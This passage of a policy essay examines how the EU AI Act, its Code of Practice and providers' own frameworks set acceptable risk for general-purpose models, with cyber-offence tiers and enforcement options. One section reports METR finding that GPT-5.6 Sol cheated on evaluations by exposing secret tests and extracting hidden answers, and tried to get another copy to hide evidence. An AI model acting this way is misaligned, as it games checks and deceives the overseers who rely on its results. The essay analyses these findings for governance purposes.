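| Provider's own method | Provider | Commission assesses whether it is adequate | Available |

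The Code of Practice is the only one of the first four that exists. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its Safety and Security chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. National delegations vote on European standards, but they did not vote on the Code. The Commission and a board of member state representatives assessed it as adequate in August 2025.

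Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It still has considerable practical benefit, because the European Commission has told signatories that it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers and must demonstrate compliance another way. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, while Meta declined to sign the Code.

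A harmonised standard would put providers in a stronger position, but nobody has begun one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, says that the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The standards being prepared cover only high-risk systems. *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

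The Commission may no longer have to request standards for general-purpose AI models. Article 40 originally obliged it to do so "as applicable", but the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 introduced wording that mentions only high-risk systems and the product laws they fall under. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), finds it unclear how much of the old paragraph the new wording replaces. Under Article 40, providers who follow a cited standard for these models are still presumed to comply with the obligations it covers, if such a standard ever appears.

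The missing request also prevents the Commission from adopting common specifications, which Article 41 allows only after the Commission has requested a standard and failed to get a suitable one. Article 41 gives providers who follow common specifications the same presumption of conformity as those who follow harmonised standards, although the Commission's published answers describe the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". To set a level of acceptable risk with that legal effect, the Commission would first have to request a standard.

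Article 56 allowed the Commission to adopt common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Neither happened, so the Commission currently has no grounds under Article 56 to write its own rules, though the AI Office could perhaps change its assessment later.

The European Union gave late standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. By contrast, the Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025 without a request for a standard. The Code probably explains the difference.

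### What the Code means by "state of the art"

The Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art but does not define the term. The Code's glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time.

The Code's definition of "state of the art", unlike the one in EN 45020, does not require findings to be consolidated, and it also covers governance, such as how a company organises its decisions about risk. On the German ladder, the Code's "best practice" resembles the lowest step, the generally accepted rules of technology, although a practice needs acceptance from only a handful of companies to qualify. The Code's "state of the art" is at least as high as the second step.

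Suppose a research group publishes a better test of how well a model can hack, one that gives the model specialist tools earlier tests lacked. The committee writing standards for high-risk systems could leave the test out until the field had accepted it, but a signatory to the Code would probably have to adopt it as soon as the evidence for it looked sound. Article 55 fits this case awkwardly because it requires "standardised" protocols, and the newest methods are seldom standardised.

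The Code applies the strict term "state of the art" mainly to methods. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to evaluate a model, work out how it might cause harm and estimate the risk. Safety measures and acceptance criteria must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Samwald and colleagues add in a recital that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

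The strict term has one possible link to the level of risk. A provider's Safety and Security Framework, which contains its acceptance criteria, must be state of the art as a whole. If one provider's criteria were plainly weaker than its competitors', the AI Office could argue that its Framework was no longer state of the art. That argument would be less convincing if the competitors relaxed their criteria too.

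### Cyber offence, from the named risk to the release decision

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The legislator mentioned offensive cyber capabilities only in the Act's preamble, so the Code's drafters were the ones who made assessing cyber offence mandatory for signatories. The Code describes it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but gives no figures for "large-scale" or "significantly".

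The provider then writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in the control software of water utilities. The provider chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are appropriate.

Next, the provider defines risk tiers. For the four named risks it has to use tiers and may not substitute another kind of criterion. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider also has to outline which protective measures each tier would require. An invented set of tiers for cyber offence could look like this:

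| Tier | Test attacks the model completes, out of 50 | Measures before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fewer than 15 | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | 15 to 39 | Training to refuse attack requests, checks on suspicious accounts |
| 3 | 40 or more | Full capabilities only for vetted customers |

These tiers would meet the formal conditions for a model that completes 34 attacks. Another provider could start its third tier at 48, or set looser conditions for release at that tier. The Code requires each provider to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, but it does not describe any capability that would be too dangerous to release.

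The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the campaign group's comparison of AI companies, summarises this step as setting "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That goes further than the Code, which requires the tiers to be measurable but lets a provider define them by test scores, without estimating the risk itself. The indicator lists the frameworks of five companies, two of which, OpenAI's (April 2025) and Anthropic's (May 2025), came out before the final Code. The Code's drafters were therefore partly giving legal significance to a practice that providers had already begun.

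The Code is much more specific about evaluation. Providers must test a version of the model with as few safety measures as possible, because a model trained to refuse can look harmless until someone gets around the refusals. Testers must be as skilled and well equipped as the attackers in the scenarios, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should normally have at least 20 business days for testing. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. The provider picks these evaluators, but the Code sets the qualifications they need.

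After the tests, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a probability distribution or in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". European railway law, by contrast, sets numerical limits on failure rates. Researchers have far less evidence for estimating the risk of cyber-attacks than engineers have for estimating brake failures, which is a fair reason to allow estimates in words. However, verbal estimates from two providers are hard to compare.

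The provider must also leave a safety margin, and in setting it must consider that the model may improve after the test, that testers may have missed some of its abilities and that users may get around the safeguards. The provider again chooses the size of the margin. If the third tier starts at 40 attacks, a 10 per cent margin lowers the line to 36, and the model that completes 34 stays below it. A 20 per cent margin lowers the line to 32, and the model needs the stricter measures. If outsiders later build tools that improve its results by a fifth, it will complete about 41 attacks, and a provider that chose the 10 per cent margin will already have released it under the tier 2 measures.

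The provider itself decides whether to go ahead with a model. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the system's clearest rule on when a provider must stop, but the legislator did not write it. A provider that chooses its own means of compliance is not bound by this rule and has only the general duty to mitigate systemic risks.

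The provider must send the AI Office its Framework within five business days of adopting it. It must send a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. The Model Report must justify why the risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Office can use these documents to challenge the provider, but the provider doesn't need its approval before releasing the model.

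### Levels that the drafters did set

The Code is specific on some points. Article 55 requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, but the Code describes the attacker that providers must plan for when protecting a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without its safeguards. The attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the company. An inspector assessing a smart lock under the Cyber Resilience Act has no such description.

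The drafters also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, where the legislator had written "without undue delay". A provider has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The Code also uses existing models as a benchmark. A provider can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Light tests must show that the new model is no more capable, and the provider must have no reason to expect different or greater risks. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code appeared and the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The drafters therefore came close to setting the acceptable level of risk at that of the models on sale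 in mid-2025. The Commission similarly took existing railway safety as its baseline for trains, but railways had a long accident record to support that choice.

The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable one. This makes sense for a single provider, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one that is freely available. But a company that publishes a very capable model also lowers the protection that the Code requires of competitors with weaker models.

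### Provider-set criteria in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code in 2025 and have since shown that a company can change the criteria it sets for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for increasingly capable models, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

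A competitor's position may reduce how much good a pause by Anthropic would do, because attackers could use the rival's model instead, but it doesn't change what Anthropic's own model could do in an attacker's hands. The Code lets providers consider the capabilities of other models on the market, so Anthropic could make the argument about rivals in its Framework. It would still have to conclude that the risk was acceptable, because Measure 4.2 contains no exception for companies in a close race. Anthropic's public policy also need not match the Framework it gives the AI Office.

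To change its Framework, a provider only has to record how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office. Tightening the lead limit for toys, by contrast, required a new directive.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for dangerous capabilities and a Critical level above it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full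 cyber capabilities.

In this case, the "Critical" level determined which safeguards OpenAI applied but did not rule out selling the model. The company then judged that a restricted release was safe enough. The Code permits this approach and lists staged access for vetted users among its examples of safety measures. OpenAI's criteria clearly had some effect, since the company held up work and withheld capabilities that customers would have paid for. But OpenAI itself decided that a Critical model could be released at all.

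Astra also triggers the Code's rule that there must be at least one tier the model has not reached. Unless OpenAI has a cyber tier above Critical, it would have to add one to comply with the Code. The rule makes providers plan for the next model, but it also means that they can add a higher tier each time a model reaches the top one.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists recalls, access to models and requests for information among the Office's enforcement tools. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to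 comply.

The Office can evaluate a model itself and, if the results raise serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, ask the provider to reduce that risk or take the model off the market. A public authority would then be deciding how much risk is too much, but usually after release and without a figure in the Act to rely on. It would be easier for the Office to show that a provider had breached its own Framework, for instance because a model had reached a tier without the promised safeguards, than to argue that the provider had put the tier in the wrong place.

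So far the Office has relied mainly on talks. It has held technical compliance dialogues with companies since 2025, according to official guidance summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office expects these dialogues to intensify after August 2026, and expects to use formal powers where they are not enough. According to Verdict, a business news site, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and the national authorities, and people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool.

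Dialogue suits a field where testing methods change every few months and the companies have most of the expertise. It also keeps the reasoning out of public view. Under the Act, information the Office obtains through Article 55 is confidential, and signatories need only publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. If the Office persuaded a provider to start its third cyber tier at 40 test attacks instead of 48, other providers and the public might never find out.

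The Commission has also begun to publish studies of what the Code means. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It reads the commitment as lawyers read legislation, by its wording, context and purpose, although the Code is a voluntary text written by independent experts. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers providers a checklist.

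Commitment 8 distinguishes overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about the risk. A provider that follows the Code's model arrangement is presumed to have allocated these responsibilities properly. Under that arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The executives who run those activities, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risk and manage the company's response to serious incidents.

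## Whether the split holds for catastrophic AI risk

The EU's division of work has served machines and lifts tolerably well, even where a committee or a manufacturer ended up choosing how much risk was acceptable. Anyone who wants to rely on it against catastrophic AI risk has to accept five premises:

1. Officials can apply the law's objective without a standard.
2. The choice of technical means does not change the level of protection.
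3. The people who write the standard can draw on a consolidated state of the art.
4. Failures show up, and authorities can correct them in time.
5. The people who write the standard answer to the public.

Machinery law works well enough even though the first two conditions are only partly met, because accidents reveal weak standards and authorities then have time to act. General-purpose models with systemic risk have no harmonised standard, so the Code of Practice and the providers' own Frameworks are used instead.

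### Applying the objective without a standard

To use Article 55 against a careful provider, an official has to show how much risk remains and why it is too much. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found several defensible readings of each term.

The probability of harm depends on whether the assessor measures it per conversation or per year. Suppose a model gives an attacker decisive help in one conversation out of 100 billion. The risk per conversation is negligible. But if people hold a billion conversations a day with the model, it will give such help between three and four times a year on average, and the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 97 per cent. The yearly figure better fits the Act's concern with harm that spreads at scale,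 but Article 55 does not require the official to use it.

Combining probability with severity can also obscure catastrophic risk. Suppose one model contributes to 20 deaths a year through many small accidents, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills ten million people. The second contributes to ten deaths a year on average, so an official who multiplies probability by severity would rank it as safer. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot and propose assessing severity first. They consider that closer to the Act, which bans some AI practices however rarely they cause harm. But their argument concerns the rules for AI systems, and Article 55 contains no such ban.

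The EU postponed the high-risk duties because it wanted standards in place first, which also counts against the premise. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that neither the Act nor the standards are likely to answer the legal and political questions that the essential requirements raise.

Defenders can reply that courts often give meaning to open-ended words, and that mass casualties are easier to recognise than an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Nobody needs a standard to see that a model that guides a novice through making a deadly virus must not go on sale without safeguards. This is a good answer for extreme cases, but it does not help with a model that might guide a trained biologist to the same result one time in fifty.

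### How a scoring rule changes the verdict

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

The model often cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR used for scoring, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

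A law that barred models with a time horizon above 24 hours from general sale would set a limit about as precise as the one on lead in toys.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict under the 24-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | May go on sale |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Barred |
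| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Barred |

Whether the model would be allowed depends on a scoring rule that no legislator would think to write. In the first two rows, it also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the provider had to show that its model was under the limit, the model would be barred even with cheating counted as failure, because the upper end of that range is 40 hours. If the authority had to prove a breach, the model would be allowed even with cheating left out, because the lower end is then 13 hours.

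The right way to treat cheating is not obvious. Counting it as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the work. But a model that finds a hidden answer has shown a skill that an attacker could use, and lawmakers trying to prevent catastrophic misuse might want to count it. METR thought the amount of cheating could also depend on how it worded the tasks. It did not regard any of the three figures as robust, and relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An official applying a fixed limit could not use judgement in this way.

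Time horizons measure ability at software work and give little direct evidence of danger. Tests of hacking ability are more direct, but their results also depend on the model's budget. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum trigger for all companies, under which a provider would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could sometimes complete an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On this test, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes) improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails every run on a small budget may therefore succeed on a larger one.

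The number of runs also affects whether a model triggers the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model that truly succeeds 5 per cent of the time would trigger the safeguards in about 40 per cent of evaluations with ten runs and about 92 per cent of evaluations with fifty.

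Fixing the budget, the software and the number of runs in advance, as they propose, would guarantee every provider the same treatment and leave less room for what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the interpretation of risk that suits it. But it would not guarantee the right level of protection. The tobacco directive also fixed its test method, and smokers still inhaled far more than the limits appeared to allow.

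### Whether a consolidated state of the art exists

The standards bodies define the state of the art by reference to consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on managing the risks of the most advanced models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that nobody has published an authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk, although governments made this a goal at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

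The companies' safety policies are more alike in outline than in content. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR compared twelve published policies in 2025 and found dangerous-capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. For cyber-attacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off deciding on a cyber threshold, then removed the category from its policy in February 2026.

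Most of these thresholds treat capability as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that this leaves out the circumstances that turn an ability into harm, such as who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. Companies also judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline they choose themselves, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If every company compares itself with the others, total risk can rise without any of them noticing. The same objection applies to the Code's exemptions for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

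Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' cyber thresholds into one unit. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected harm in a year as

*H = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the share that succeed and *h* the harm from each success. AI is responsible for the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs €1 million, which comes to €20 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes €60 million, of which AI adds €40 million. A further factor reflects how the company releases the model. If vetting customers cuts attackers' access to a tenth, the added harm falls to €4 million.

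The calculation becomes speculative once real figures are used. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth of that estimate. Under the central assumptions, a provider could keep the added harm below $1 billion a year only by reducing attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what unrestricted public access would give them. Most of the other values are the paper's own assumptions, and it describes its results as illustrative.

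The evidence is weakest on safeguards. To check whether a company reaches such a target, an auditor would need to know how often its identity checks admit the wrong customer, how often attackers get past its monitoring and how easily they bypass the model's refusals. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a figure.

Defenders can answer that a standard can be written before the science is settled. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as how stable results remain when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, and requiring laboratories to report how much their results vary. With such a standard, METR's readers could have known how far to trust each figure. It would improve the measurements even if nobody agreed on a limit.

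The speed of standard-setting is a harder problem. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. In the 32-step attack, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though with the smaller budget. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of ten runs at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. A committee that had started work in August 2024 on a 24-month schedule would have published its standard in August 2026, with tests written for models that could barely start the attack. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, because the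 best models already solved about 93 per cent of it.

### Failures that show up too late

If a press standard allowed a guard that failed ten times as often as expected, injuries on 100,000 presses running a total of 200 million hours a year would reveal the mistake, and the Commission could withdraw its reference to the standard. Workers would be injured first, but the mistake would be corrected.

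A catastrophe gives no such warning, and a record without one proves little. If none has happened in *n* years, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant and year as unacceptable. It would take 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe, or 600 years with 50 models on the market, to show from experience alone that an AI model's yearly risk of causing one is below the same figure. After one year without a catastrophe, a single model's record rules out only a yearly probability above 95 per cent.

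A provider could instead report that no catastrophe has occurred and put the probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this method rewards providers for collecting little data, since unrecorded harm also counts as zero. They mention using the upper end of the uncertainty range as a cautious alternative.

Other industries also have to prevent accidents that are too harmful to wait for and study. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot test for that long, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, which they can observe. Anterola and colleagues similarly estimate the chance that a cyber-attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance at each of five stages, the whole attack succeeds 33 per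 cent of the time, but at 70 per cent per stage it succeeds only 17 per cent of the time. An error of ten percentage points at each stage can therefore roughly halve the estimate, and the figures for the stages come largely from expert judgement.

The better defence of this premise is that smaller incidents give warning of larger ones. A model would help with one hospital break-in before it helped with a hundred, and the Code requires providers to report serious incidents within days. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse.

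METR cautioned, however, that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought no test before release could settle whether they had, since the testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Authorities that wait for visible failures might therefore see fewer of them as the danger grows.

Correction also requires that someone can still withdraw the product. The AI Office can order a provider to take a model off the market, but it cannot recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters, and those people can remove its safeguards. Correction is most plausible for cyber offence, where defenders can repair software after the first attacks, and much less plausible for a pathogen that spreads by itself.

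### Who answers for the level

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of JTC 21, the committee for the high-risk standards, came from industry (reported in Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). The committee's own survey gave a different result. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) stated that transparency is a principle of international standardisation and part of the committee's code of conduct. The European Ombudsman was still asking for more transparency in November 2026.

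One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Others said that multinational companies gain influence over several votes by placing experts in several national committees at once. OpenAI and some other developers of advanced models were largely absent because they had no tradition of standards work and little reason to start.

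For catastrophic risks the public has even less say, because providers set the criteria themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0 per cent for how it set its risk tolerance. The reviewers found no evidence that it had asked the public which risks were acceptable or sought guidance from regulators. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) claims that technologists across the industry are setting limits that require democratic deliberation.

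Outside evaluators do not fill the gap. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

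Defenders can point out that the experts work under elected legislators, who passed the Act and can amend it, and that the Commission and the member states' board judged the Code adequate. Wider participation can also slow the work. Roberts and Ziosi heard that newcomers to standards committees reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed. These are reasonable points about drafting a document, but they do less to justify the level of risk, because no minister or member of the Parliament has ever voted on what that level should be for these models, and the Frameworks that contain the providers' criteria are mostly confidential.

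### The case for keeping the split

Even if several premises are weak, the division of work may still be better than the alternatives. The law remains binding whatever the Code or a Framework contains, so a provider cannot escape Article 55 by writing lenient criteria for itself. This protects the public well against negligence and deceit, but less well against a careful provider with a high tolerance for risk, because the law sets no level of acceptable risk to enforce.

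Legislators also lack expertise and speed, as the 602 pages of car directives showed, although the EU can move quickly when it wants to. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. This lack is a much stronger reason to delegate the choice of tests than the choice of acceptable risk levels. A test for hacking ability may be useless within a year, but a limit on the yearly chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack does not become outdated as models change.

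Supervisors can intervene where the law is vague, and the AI Office has had the power to do so since August 2026. Anterola and colleagues consider the EU's Code one of the few ways a common minimum could become enforceable. The AI Office can go further than California's law on advanced AI, which penalises a company only for breaking its own framework.

German nuclear law, which the Kalkar judges upheld, is the best precedent for open wording, but it relied on licensing. Britain's nuclear regulator has since added an upper limit of one in 10,000 and a level of one in a million, below which it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. Nuclear law has thus used open terms, but public authorities decided what they meant before anyone switched on a reactor.

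Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, each provider has to devise its own way to demonstrate safety, and assessors have to work through evidence that differs from one provider to the next. This is a fair description of general-purpose models today, and a good reason to standardise how safety is demonstrated.

### Four remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to set the limits on risk in the law. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes writing limits on intolerable risk into regulation, because industry has not shown that it can judge such risks alone. It cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent wanted third parties to set the limits, and almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt a model that crossed one. The New Approach allows this, since Article 3 of the 2008 Decision permits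 detailed rules in legislation where essential requirements would not protect the public adequately.

Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but they set no limit on how probable such an event may be. The EU could easily adopt a similar definition, which would separate catastrophe from the many lesser harms within "systemic risk".

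A probability limit would be harder to adopt. Legislators would have to defend in public the number of deaths they accept, and nobody could yet check compliance for biological weapons. They might prefer to leave the figure to a delegated act, which the Commission can update more easily. But the EU Treaty reserves the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and the Council, and a limit on the chance of mass casualties looks like an essential element.

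Common specifications would keep the work with the Commission. Yeung and Shaw propose them for digital products whose standards provoke serious political disagreement (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*), though they were writing mainly about high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission could adopt them only after requesting a standard and failing to get a suitable one. It would then depend on much the same small group of experts, many of whom work for the providers.

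A third group of proposals would use standards to set methods and have a public authority set the required levels, as with the Eurocodes for buildings. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that companies could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. Roberts and Ziosi would confine the traditional standards bodies to well-established matters such as management procedures, and let newer organisations, including government AI safety institutes, write the detailed tests. The drawback is that more bodies would be involved, and companies could look for the most lenient. The authority would have to approve the test as well as the limit, because changing the scoring rule can make the limit ineffective.

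AI safety institutes have the knowledge but may lack the mandate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers a route in which only the states that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit would agree on standards, such as safety thresholds. It rates this route high for expertise and speed of response but low for legitimacy.

Public deliberation is meant to make the criteria legitimate. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends deliberative polls on how much existential risk is acceptable. In these polls, ordinary citizens receive information and discuss a question before giving their views. Ziosi and colleagues mention panels of affected groups as another way to inform the criteria. Deliberation takes time, and its results bind nobody unless legislators act on them. Supporters of the polls also fear "existential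 fatigue", in which people turn away from risks that seem remote.

| Remedy | Who proposes it | What it would improve | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level in the Act or a delegated act | *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | Officials could apply the objective directly | Politicians must defend a figure that nobody can yet check for some risks |
| Common specifications | Yeung and Shaw | A public body would answer for the text | Few independent experts, and a legal obstacle for general-purpose models |
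| Standards for methods, public authority for levels | Anterola and colleagues; Roberts and Ziosi | Results would be comparable and tests easier to update | The authority must master the tests, and someone must enforce the result |
| Public deliberation on levels | *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* | Citizens would have a say in the level | Slow, tiring and not binding |

The remedies work better together than alone. A deliberative poll could give legislators the confidence to set a risk level, and a standard could specify how to test whether it is met. But none of the remedies makes a catastrophe easier to observe in advance, so authorities would still have to decide many cases on poor evidence.

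Legislators could decide in advance who bears that doubt, as German nuclear law does by placing it on the applicant. This requires neither a mature science nor an agreed probability. If the hypothetical 24-hour limit applied to the upper end of the uncertainty range, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it under all three treatments of cheating, and the dispute over cheating would no longer matter. But such a rule would also block models that are probably harmless. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was no great advance on its rivals, yet this rule would have kept it off the market.
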